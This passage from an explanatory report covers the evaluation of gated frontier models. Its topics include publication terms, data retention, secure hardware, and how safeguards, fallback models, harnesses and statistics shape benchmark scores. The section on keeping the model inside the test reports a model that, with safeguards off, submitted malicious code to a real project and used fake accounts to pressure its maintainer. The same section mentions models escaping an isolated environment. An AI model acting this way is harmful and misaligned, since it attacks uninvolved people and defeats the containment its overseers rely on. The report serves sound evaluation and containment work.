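The clauses aren't always enforceable. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from using a licence term that restricted reviews and benchmark results. But the court found the wording deceptive, so the ruling didn't outlaw every such clause. A volunteer who maintains a benchmark is unlikely to want to challenge one in court.

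Some companies have adopted a fairer rule. In 2021 the data company Databricks dropped its DeWitt clause and allowed customers to publish benchmarks. But if a competitor tests Databricks, Databricks may test the competitor's products and publish the results, whatever the competitor's terms say. Amazon Web Services has a similar term. It also requires anyone who publishes a result to include enough information for others to repeat the test, which does more for accuracy than a veto would.

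The standard business terms that Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2025 had no general ban on publishing test results, but they restricted using the services to develop competing models. Ranking models isn't the same as building one, but an evaluator that also sells an AI product, as Kolega.Dev does, would be wise to get the vendor's view in writing.

For gated models, the special access agreement matters more than the standard terms. XBOW seems to have needed permission to publish its findings. The verification programmes' rules don't mention benchmarks, so it is unclear whether an approved evaluator may publish results.

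It is safest to settle publication terms before the first run, when neither side knows the score. An evaluator could ask for a sentence such as "The evaluator may publish all scores and test settings 14 days after sending them to the vendor." A second sentence could let the vendor remove security-sensitive details, provided the evaluator can say that details were removed. If a vendor refuses those terms, the evaluator can still go ahead, but should state next to the score that the vendor could have blocked its publication.

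## Protecting test questions and dangerous results

Even an evaluator with a firm right to publish has to send its questions to the vendor's or a cloud company's computers. The evaluator wants to keep those questions out of later models' training data, but the vendor of a dangerous model wants to store every request for a while to spot misuse. In June 2026, this conflict kept a well-known benchmark from testing Claude Fable 5.

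### ARC Prize and Claude Fable 5

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests. In the first two versions, a model is given a few solved examples of a coloured-grid puzzle and must work out the rule to fill in a new grid. The third version consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. Nothing in these tests is dangerous, but they only work if the puzzles are new to the model.

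ARC-AGI-2 has 120 private tasks, which only a few trusted parties can see, and 120 "semi-private" ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, warns that the semi-private tasks could leak because they have passed through companies' servers. To limit that risk, ARC Prize requires every company it tests to agree to zero data retention, meaning the company doesn't store prompts or answers after replying.

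Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with a rule that it would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests and said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their secret prompts. Epoch AI did run FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

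The retention rule doesn't cover Claude Opus 5, so ARC Prize didn't have this problem with it. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified scores as of 24 July, including 90.4% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2.

The dispute over Fable has since ended in practice. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, and Fable 5.2 at 98.5%, 93.8% and 97.72% on ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3. The Fable 5 entry is dated 9 June, the model's release date, but ARC Prize must have run the test later. The listing doesn't give the data terms. ARC Prize still requires zero data retention from everyone, and Anthropic can authorise exceptions, so an exception is the most likely explanation. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have no ARC-AGI-3 score, but this may be unrelated to retention, since Opus 5.5 has none either.

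ARC Prize's caution seems justified. The Decoder reported an analysis by the AI company Poetiq, which found that many language models do significantly worse on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones. A leak would also be hard to notice. ARC Prize watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, which may narrow if the hidden tasks get out. But if six of the 120 tasks leaked, and a model would have solved 60% of them anyway, the leak would add about 2.4 correct answers, or two percentage points, and luck alone can move a score that far.

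Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop developers from training models on similar ones, though. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, two weeks after GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

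### Anthropic's retention rules

Anthropic still applies the 30-day rule by default to every Fable and Mythos model from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 onwards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and each may look harmless on its own.

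By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic also promises not to train on the data without permission. If it keeps these promises, the questions won't be used to train the next Claude. The evaluator still has to trust Anthropic to keep its word and to protect the data for a month.

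For a security benchmark, the exceptions matter more than the 30-day retention period. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged material for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention. Coloured grids are unlikely to be flagged, but an exploit benchmark consists largely of requests that the safety systems are meant to flag. An evaluator could negotiate zero retention and still have much of its test stored on Anthropic's servers until 2028. Evaluators would be wise to ask beforehand how Anthropic treats flags on an account it has approved for this work.

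Anthropic's *Covered Models* temporarily offers zero retention to eligible customers who use the Fable models for "their own internal business applications". The offer doesn't mention evaluators, and running a public benchmark doesn't fit that phrase well. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic lets eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program keep zero retention if they already have it. A new member without it gets the 30-day rule unless Anthropic makes an exception. Zero retention doesn't cover consumer plans, so an individual who uses Mythos through an ordinary paid plan can't get it.

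Anthropic plans to replace these temporary arrangements with a system it announced in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the activity records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of the records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to build cyberattacks, and send any alert to the customer, without any Anthropic employee having to read anything. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August. Anthropic planned to make its system broadly available in the autumn, but in early December it was still describing the temporary terms for Mythos 5.2.

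For an evaluator, this would remove the stored copy at Anthropic, which was ARC Prize's main objection. But it suits a bank better than a small benchmark. A bank's security team can investigate an alert about an employee, whereas if two volunteers run a benchmark, the alert goes to the people who caused it. Anthropic therefore has a reason to be more selective about which evaluators it admits.

### Contracts and fresh questions

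A zero-retention contract is the simplest remedy, but an evaluator can lose its protection by accident. Anthropic's batch service, a natural choice for a test with thousands of prompts, stores data for 29 days. Its code execution tool keeps data for up to 30 days, and the contract doesn't cover its web playground. The software doesn't block customers with zero retention from using the batch service or the code tool, so whoever writes the harness has to know to avoid them. ARC Prize also turns off web search, because a model that searches for help with a puzzle may send the puzzle to other websites.

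Fresh questions make retention much less of a problem, because a leak does little damage if nobody will use the question again. The evaluator writes a new set, runs every model on it within a few days and then publishes it. ARC Prize does this more slowly, releasing a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year. In code security, newly patched flaws in projects such as curl provide a steady supply of new questions.

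New questions make scores hard to compare over time. Suppose a rival model scores 62% in March, and a gated model scores 58% on a new set in September. If an unchanged public model scored 50% in March and 40% in September, the September questions were evidently harder. Although the gated model's score is lower, it beat the public model by 18 points, while the rival beat it by only 12. Rerunning a public model takes little work, but preparing a good answer key takes weeks, so few volunteers could produce a new set for every release.

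### A neutral host

The two sides could also put the model and the questions on a computer that neither controls. ARC Prize does something close to this when it verifies open-source entries. The entrant submits a complete program in an online notebook, and ARC Prize checks the code, swaps in the hidden tasks and runs it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that all the winning entries in this year's competition can run offline, so they don't need to send the questions anywhere. The best entry solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

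Anthropic won't submit Mythos in a notebook, since anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can copy it. A cloud company is a more realistic host. Amazon and Google already offer Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. In June, AWS required customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share data with the model's provider, so going through Amazon wouldn't have helped ARC Prize. But under Anthropic's current rules, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google when customers use the model through those companies' main AI platforms.

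Neither company is a very neutral host, however, because both have invested in Anthropic and Google sells competing models. A government institute has fewer conflicts of interest, but it would need its own computing power to run a frontier model, or a vendor willing to lend it some.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. They can also produce a signed statement of exactly which program is running, which engineers call attestation. Together, these features could let a vendor and an evaluator run a test without showing each other their secrets:

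1. The vendor and evaluator agree on a small program that will load the model, ask the questions and report only the score. Both inspect its code.
2. A machine starts the program in protected memory. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. Each side checks the signature and the hash. The vendor then sends the encrypted model and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, with keys that only this program can use.
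4. The program runs the test and releases the score, along with signed hashes of the model and the question set.

The vendor no longer needs a log of the requests, because the evaluator can't ask for anything outside the test and never sees the model's answers. The hashes also give readers a better record, because anyone can compare them if the vendor later claims that the evaluator tested the wrong version.

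Researchers have shown that the basic idea works on public models. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on the open model Llama 3.1. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Marcin Chrapek and colleagues found that protected models on Nvidia's H100 chips processed 4–8% less text per second, and that the slowdown shrank as the workload grew. At that rate, the $128 run on DeepsecBench would have cost about $5 to $11 more. The slowdown could be greater for a frontier model, which has to run across many chips that all need protection.

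Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers and forge the signed statements. A vendor that ran the test in its own data centre could in principle do the same, so secure hardware works best with a neutral host.

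The hashes also don't show that the tested model is the one customers get. To show that, the vendor would have to run its public service on similar hardware and publish the same hash. A security test is harder to enclose than a quiz, because the model needs tools and a target to attack, and these must be inside the protected area or cut off from everything else. For now, a contract and a fresh set of questions are much easier to arrange.

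### Publishing results without publishing attacks

Some results are as sensitive as the test questions. The transcript of a security test, for example, may contain a working attack, an unpatched flaw, or a method that would work on other software. By contrast, ARC Prize can post a model's answers to its public puzzles and replays of its games because nobody can use them to do harm.

An evaluator can nearly always publish the overall score, the settings and the cost. If the test uses old flaws that maintainers have patched, the evaluator can usually publish the result for each flaw too. With live software, publishing even individual results is risky, since attackers could learn where to look from a table showing that a model broke into a named program.

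When transcripts are unpublished, as with ExploitBench's Mythos runs, readers can't check whether the grader made mistakes or the model found a shortcut. Having a second reviewer read some of the transcripts partly solves this. If the grader wrongly accepted ten of a model's 200 recorded successes, a reviewer who reads 40 of them at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The evaluator must not choose the 40, and it should finalize the full set of transcripts before the draw so that it can't quietly replace a bad one.

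Hashes are an easy way to show that the set of transcripts hasn't changed. The evaluator publishes a hash of each transcript on the same day as the score, and the reviewer checks that the files match the hashes. Separate hashes also let the evaluator release one transcript later without releasing the rest.

However, a hash of a very short document can reveal its contents. If the document names only one line of a million-line program, an attacker can hash every possibility in seconds and see which one matches. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document before hashing it, then keeping the number secret until releasing it with the document.

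Releasing transcripts after a delay restores more of the lost verification. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally publishes the details of a flaw 30 days after a timely patch, so that users have time to install it. Benchmark operators could do the same, but some transcripts would stay secret for a long time because overloaded maintainers are slow to patch. Some transcripts may never be safe to publish, since a patch doesn't make it safe to reveal a general method of attack.

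The evaluator has to protect the unpublished transcripts in the meantime. It should report any new flaw to the software's maintainer immediately, encrypt the files, and decide in advance who may open them and when to delete them. Anthropic's planned monitoring system would add to this work, because the customer's cloud account would hold a second record of every attack the model wrote.

### Keeping the model inside the test

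An evaluator that runs a model with its safeguards off also has to stop it from attacking anything outside the test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with cyber safeguards off and internet access on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

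*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test didn't lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Evaluators therefore have to make the attack impossible, because they can't rely on a warning in the prompt or on the model's own account of what it would do.

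That is awkward with a gated model, because the harness needs an internet connection to reach the vendor's servers. Evaluators usually solve this with two machines. The harness runs on the first, whose internet access is limited to the vendor's servers. The model's commands run on the second, which has no internet connection and accepts instructions only from the harness. The evaluator copies any software the model will need onto the second machine beforehand and keeps real passwords and keys off it.

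OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, so the evaluator should also try to break out of the test environment before the first run. During the test, someone has to watch the network traffic and be able to stop everything immediately. The evaluator also needs a contact at the vendor who will answer at night, and a plan for warning anyone whose systems the model reaches.

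One of Anthropic's arguments for storing requests is that it helps detect models misbehaving on their own, as well as people misusing them. An evaluator who persuades Anthropic to store nothing removes part of that protection, and has to be able to show that its own monitoring is good enough to replace it.

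## What exactly a published score measures

Evaluators usually publish one number beside the model's name, but that number also depends on the version tested, the safeguards that were on, the harness, and how much time and money the model could spend. Changing any of these can move a score by more than the gap between two rival models.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at security work than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that part of the disagreement came from confusing two checkpoints. Some early benchmark scores were for an internal checkpoint very close to GPT-5.5, not the stronger April version that Glasswing partners were using.

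The difference between the two checkpoints showed in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The April version completed Cooling Tower, one of the institute's simulated networks, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview, so readers could tell which one a score belonged to only if the evaluator gave a date or a label.

A score also depends on the version of the benchmark. An index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) had ten tests when Claude Fable 5 launched in June and nine when Claude Opus 5 came out. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Opus 5 a score of 61 on the nine-test version. Fable 5 scored 60 on the same tests. At its launch, Fable 5 had scored 64.9 on the ten-test version, so comparing that score with Opus 5's would wrongly suggest that Opus 5 was almost four points worse.

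### What safeguards do to a score

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so comparing them in the same harness is a good way to measure the effect of the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) does this for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, a classifier flagged something and Claude Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If the whole 3.7-point gap came from those trials, their success rate was about 18 points lower than it would have been with Mythos (3.7 ÷ 0.209).

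On SWE-bench Pro, where models fix problems in real software, the gap was only 0.3 points. ProgramBench, where models rebuild a program without seeing its source code, is at the other extreme. Anthropic published no separate Fable score for it because the cyber classifiers block that kind of work.

An evaluator has to decide how to count the flagged tasks. In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers them automatically and the user gets a notice. The API refuses them by default and gives a reason, but developers can turn on fallback to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that answers in Claude Code gave no sign of the switch, which showed up only as its own entry in the logs, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable with Opus's answers.

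The choice can greatly change a model's score. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, turned fallback on because Fable refused so many biology and security questions. With fallback on, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and ranked second. When every refusal was counted as a failure, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

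The lower figure doesn't mean Fable knows less science. If Opus 4.8 answered 93% of the diverted questions correctly, then Fable refused about 40% of the test and answered about 93% of the rest correctly. Mythos 5, without the safeguards, scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own run.

Fable scored 75.14% on Vals AI's main index with fallback and 74.92% without it. The scores were close because few of the tasks in that index set off the classifiers.

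Artificial Analysis tested Fable before launch in cooperation with Anthropic. Fable fell back to Opus on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, and Artificial Analysis included the Opus answers in its score of 64.9. Anthropic had said that fallback affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right, since graduate-level science questions are more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use.

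### Three scores from one run

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate another score for that model, which was released in September. The fallback models this time were Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. The last column below uses only the tasks that Fable finished without a fallback model, with counts calculated from Vals AI's percentages.

| Test | Fallback answers counted | Fallback counted as failure | Tasks with fallback | Score on the remaining tasks |
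|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 195 of 262 | 41.8% (28 of 67) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 23 of 267 | 86.5% (211 of 244) |

On SRE Bench, the same run therefore supports a score of 23%, 11% or 42%. Each answers a different question:

- A customer who will use Fable with fallback on should look at the 23%, because that is how often the product solved the task.
- A customer whose software uses the API without fallback should look at the 11%. For that customer, a refused task is a task that didn't get done.
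- A researcher comparing the skill of two models needs the 42%, but has to score the other model on the same 67 tasks. Those tasks may be easier or harder than the 195 that set off the classifiers.

None of the three Fable scores shows how well the model would do with its safeguards off. A vetted customer, or a government worried about attacks, needs a test of Mythos to find that out. An evaluator with good logs can publish all three scores with almost no extra work.

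A model can refuse partway through a task, so tasks don't always divide neatly into those it did and those it refused. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes biology benchmarks on which most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after it had run four commands. With fallback on, a second model then takes over the partly finished work, so the result doesn't cleanly measure either model.

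### The Agents' Last Exam figures

Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, also separated Fable's own work from Opus's. It has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of work, many based on projects that professionals had already completed. The model works on a remote computer, and a script compares the files it produces with a reference solution or a list of requirements. The team has published only 150 of the tasks.

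*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives these pass rates for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5:

| Tasks | Fable 5 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fable worked alone | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work | 17.6% | Not given |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% |

The same article says that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks, which doesn't fit the table. If 35% of tasks had gone to Opus, the overall pass rate would be:

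0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%

A score of 22.0% is possible only if about 15% of tasks involved Opus, and rounding can't explain the difference. The 35% refusal rate may come from a different set of tasks, or it may include refusals that didn't lead to a fallback. GPT-5.5 stays ahead whether the correct score is 21.0% or 22.0%, but anyone quoting the refusal rate should explain what it counts.

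The table shows why both models need a score on the same tasks. On the tasks Fable did alone, it trailed GPT-5.5 by one point. Across all tasks, it trailed by two, so some of the overall gap comes from the safeguards rather than the underlying model.

### Safeguards change while the name stays the same

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June and later brought it back with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, had tested the launch version on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, for *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). When Mercor repeated the test after the model returned, Fable's score fell from 65.5% to 54.8%.

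Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* breaks down the loss. The score fell only two points, from 61.3% to 59.3%, on tasks that involve building and connecting systems, but it fell from 69.7% to 50.3% on diagnosing faults from a running system's records. Fable's score on a separate benchmark of professional-services work hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with a classifier that wrongly flags ordinary debugging as an attack and routes it to Opus 4.8, which scores 45.3% on APEX-SWE. A company that chose Fable for debugging in July, based on the June score, would have got worse results than it expected.

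Anthropic has also loosened some safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 will help more with clinical questions and that requests the company still considers risky go to Opus 5. A biology score from June therefore came from a different pair of models, under different rules, than a score would today.

These changes were visible, but Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that silently reduced its effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. After an outcry, which Willison recorded, Anthropic apologised and replaced the safeguard with ordinary, visible fallback. An evaluator who tested Fable's skill at AI research in its first days could have recorded a poor score with nothing in the logs to explain it, so for a model like this, the date of the run is as important as the version number.

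### Harness, time and attempts

Even public models on public tests get different scores from different testers. GPT-5.5 scored 81% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when the benchmark's maintainers ran it, and 83% when Anthropic ran it with the same harness and effort setting. The difference must come from the computers, the limits on them, or luck. A two-point lead over a rival on this test is therefore weak evidence that a vendor's model is better.

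Anthropic had changed to that harness because its previous one had 2.7 times as many timeouts at one effort setting. A timeout counts against a model even if it was about to succeed, which can penalise a model for thinking longer. When Endor Labs gave Fable 5 a set of 200 security-related coding tasks, the classifiers didn't block any of them, but Fable ran out of time more often than any other combination of model and harness the company had tested. It would probably have scored higher with a longer time limit.

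The number of attempts is part of the budget too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI counts one of its simulated network attacks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, while ExploitGym's score is based on a single attempt. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would be expected to score 20% under ExploitGym's rule but would have a 97% chance of passing under OpenAI's (1 − 0.8¹⁶).

The harness affects scores much more on some tests than on others. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex harness and 83% in Anthropic's run with a different harness. Semgrep found a far larger difference between harnesses in security testing.

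### Semgrep's August benchmark

Semgrep compared Mythos with 16 other model configurations on one kind of flaw, the insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. A website with this flaw looks up a record without checking who is asking, so a customer could, for example, open somebody else's invoice by changing the invoice number in the web address. Human reviewers examined 275 suspected IDORs in four codebases and judged 144 of them to be real.

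Mythos found 20 of the 144, a recall of 13.9%. Its precision was 80%, which implies 25 reports, five of them wrong. It placed fifth of 17 on precision and 15th on recall. The table shows some of the others:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% | $2.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 23.5% | $18.60 |
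| GLM 5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% | $4.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0% | 14.3% | $17.61 |
| Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% | Unknown |
| GLM 5.3 | 71.3% | 11.7% | $5.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% | $0.17 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest precision of all 17 but missed more than nine flaws in ten.

Semgrep highlighted GLM 5.2, an open model that companies can run on their own hardware, because it beat Mythos on both measures. Semgrep also listed several serious problems with the comparison. Without them, it would be remarkable that an open model beat one so dangerous that Anthropic restricts it.

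The biggest difference is that Semgrep could use Mythos only inside Claude Security, while the other models received a standard prompt. Claude Security looks for many kinds of flaws, and Semgrep reported that the tool found plenty of critical and high-risk flaws elsewhere in the test code. A tool with such a broad search may do badly on a test that counts only IDORs.

Semgrep's own results show how much the harness could matter. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses, and the best recall was 6.5 times the worst. Sol's recall was 24.7% with the standard prompt. The highest recall Semgrep reported for any harness was 72.2%. If that was Sol's best result, its worst was about 11%, lower than Mythos's. The best of the 17 main results was 5.7 times the worst, so changing the harness made more difference than changing the model. Semgrep benefits from this conclusion because it sells one of the three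 harnesses, though it kept that harness out of the main ranking for the same reason.

Running a public model inside Claude Security on the same code could separate the two effects. If Opus 5 found only about 14% of the flaws there, the product would be the likely cause of Mythos's low score. If Opus 5 still found 38%, Mythos itself would look weaker at finding IDORs. Anthropic is in the best position to run this test. XBOW avoided some of the confusion by reporting results for its two Mythos Preview set-ups separately.

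Semgrep also scored Mythos differently. It used an AI judge to check whether each Mythos report matched a known flaw, but used fixed rules for the other models. This may have helped Mythos, because an AI judge can recognise a correct report even if it points to an unexpected line of code. Semgrep said the matching rule affected its results enough that it was rerunning them.

Several of the recall figures also don't seem to use 144 as the total, a problem Semgrep didn't mention. GLM 5.2 cost $4.29 per run and $0.23 per real flaw found, which works out at about 19 flaws. Nineteen is 16.0% of 119 but only 13.2% of 144. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 also fit a total of 119. Perhaps the fixed rules couldn't handle some of the flaws, or some scans failed. GLM 5.2 apparently found 19 real flaws and Mythos found 20, so the claim that GLM beat Mythos on recall is doubtful even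 before allowing for the harness.

The gap between Mythos and Opus 5 is much harder to dismiss, but it is compatible with the evidence that Mythos is exceptional at attacks. Semgrep tested only whether models could find flaws. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had improved at finding flaws but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

### How much could be chance

Suppose the comparison had been fair in every other way. Mythos's score would still depend partly on which 144 flaws happened to be in the test. A confidence interval gives a rough idea of how much. The simplest method starts with the standard error, where p is the score and n is the number of flaws:

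√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.139 × 0.861 ÷ 144) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, which gives 8.2% to 19.5%. This method is slightly off when scores are close to zero, so statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval, in which z is 1.96:

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For 20 flaws found out of 144, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 9% to 20%. If Semgrep repeated the test many times with new samples of similar flaws, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain Mythos's true recall.

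GLM 5.2's 16.0% is well inside Mythos's confidence interval, and GLM's score is just as uncertain. If it found 19 of 119 flaws, its interval runs from about 10% to 24%. Semgrep would have needed to test each model on roughly 2,200 flaws to show that a 2.1-point gap wasn't luck. Opus 5's 38.2% is far outside Mythos's interval, and its own interval starts at about 31%, so that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The different harnesses and matching rules could still explain it, because a confidence interval doesn't account for them.

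These intervals probably understate the true uncertainty, because all the flaws come from four codebases and flaws in the same codebase tend to be similar. A single error about how one application checks permissions may cause a model to miss 20 flaws.

Running a model more times on the same tasks reduces the effect of random variation between attempts, but it doesn't make those tasks more representative of other work. Anthropic's 88.0% for Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench comes from 445 trials, made up of five attempts at each of 89 tasks.

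Evaluators also use the ± sign for different things. Vals AI prints ±2.60 beside Fable 5.1's score of 22.90% on SRE Bench. That matches one standard error for 60 successes in 262 tasks, so the 95% margin is about ±5 points. A reader who took ±2.60 for the 95% margin could see differences between models that don't exist.

### Comparing models flaw by flaw

Separate intervals for two models' scores don't account for the fact that both models took the same test. Both will probably find a flaw that is easy to spot and miss one that is very obscure. Neither result helps show which model is better, so a paired comparison uses only the flaws that one model found and the other missed.

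Suppose model A finds 20 of the 144 flaws and model B finds 30. B leads by 6.9 points, with a 95% margin of about 8.7 points, so from the totals alone the lead could easily be luck. Suppose the evaluator also publishes the list of flaws each model found, and 18 appear on both lists. A alone found 2 flaws, and B alone found 12. If the models were equally good, each of these 14 disagreements would be like a coin toss. A split at least this uneven would then happen only 1.3% of the time, so the lists are fairly strong evidence that B is better.

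The same totals can also be much weaker evidence of a difference between the tools. If only 5 flaws appeared on both lists, A would have found 15 that B missed, and B would have found 25 that A missed. A split at least that uneven happens about 15% of the time by chance. A buyer might then do best to use both tools, since together they would find 45 flaws.

Readers can't do this calculation for Mythos and GLM 5.2 because Semgrep's article gives only totals and percentages. The calculation would also require the same matching rule for both models. If an AI judge accepts a report from one model, but a fixed rule would reject the same report from the other, some of the disagreements will come from the scoring.

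### What a submission should state

Some vendors already publish many of these details. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam*, which collects scores from other sites, records that Google tested Gemini 4 Argon with a named harness, a five-hour limit and the safety filters on. For several other models, it lists the harness as "Not recorded".

The table below lists the minimum a submission should include, with Semgrep's Mythos result as a worked example. Semgrep was more open about the weaknesses of its test than most companies that sell security tools, but many gaps remain.

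| What to state | Semgrep's August article on Mythos |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of the run | "Mythos", with no version number or run date |
| Safeguards, fallback model and share of tasks affected | Not given |
| Harness and its version | Claude Security, with no version |
| Limits on time and tokens, attempts per task and cost | Not given, and Semgrep had no cost figures for Mythos |
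| Benchmark version and number of tasks | 275 labels in four codebases, 144 of them real flaws |
| Scoring rule, and any differences between tools | An AI judge for Mythos, fixed rules for the others |
| Raw counts and a confidence interval | 20 real flaws found, no interval |
| Who ran the test, and whether the vendor could block or edit the result | Semgrep ran it, and the rest is not given |
| Result for each task | Not given |

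The last row would be the easiest for the evaluator to fill in. Semgrep could number the 144 flaws and publish which ones each model found, without revealing where they are in the code. Readers could then check the totals, see whether every model faced the same flaws, and make the paired comparison themselves.
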